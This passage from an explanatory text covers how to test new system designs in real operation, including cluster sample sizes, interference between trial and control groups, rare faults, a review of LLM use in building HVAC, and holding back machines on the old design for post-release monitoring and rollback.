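*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *δ*)²

clusters. If *σ* is 3%, detecting a 5% gain takes about six clusters per group, but detecting a 1% gain takes about 140. Comparing each cluster with its own record from before the trial can reduce the variation, and halving *σ* cuts the number of clusters by three-quarters.

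A comparison with a control group can mislead if the two groups affect each other. Suppose each group normally completes 100 jobs per hour. The new rule turns away awkward jobs, which then go to machines in the control group. The group using the new rule now completes 103 jobs per hour and the control group 97. The new rule appears to give a gain of about 6%, but the total is still 200. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole clusters that do not share work, although this leaves fewer units to compare.

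Short trials also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once per 1,000 machine-days on average, a week-long trial on 100 machines has about a 50% chance of encountering it. Teams commonly expand the trial in stages, so that a serious fault affects few users before someone notices it.

Such trials aren't possible for every design. A chip's developers can't try a new layout in some of the chips without paying to manufacture a second version. Even where a partial trial is possible, researchers may not run one. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on using LLMs to run heating and cooling systems, found only four papers with evidence from pilots and none with evidence from full operation. According to the review, energy savings in a simulation are not evidence of savings in a real building until someone reproduces them there.

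### Monitoring after release

A design can pass every earlier check and still become worse than the old one when the workload changes. Tracking total performance may not reveal this. If a data centre completes 4% fewer jobs than last month, the new rule may be the cause, or the jobs may have become larger.

An operator can compare the old and new designs directly by keeping a small group of machines on the old one. If 5% of the machines stay on it, the operator gives up only about one-twentieth of the gain. The group must be large enough for the operator to detect a loss that would matter, and it should receive every other update that the rest of the system gets. Otherwise, the effects of those updates will be mixed with the effect of the design.

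Someone also has to act on what monitoring finds, or a problem can persist for a long time, as the slowdown in LLVM's sorting code did. Operators can decide in advance how large a loss should trigger a return to the old design, and keep that design ready to reinstall. If they also record the predicted gain, the baseline and the measurement method before release, they can later calculate the prediction's error and use it to correct the evaluator before the next search.
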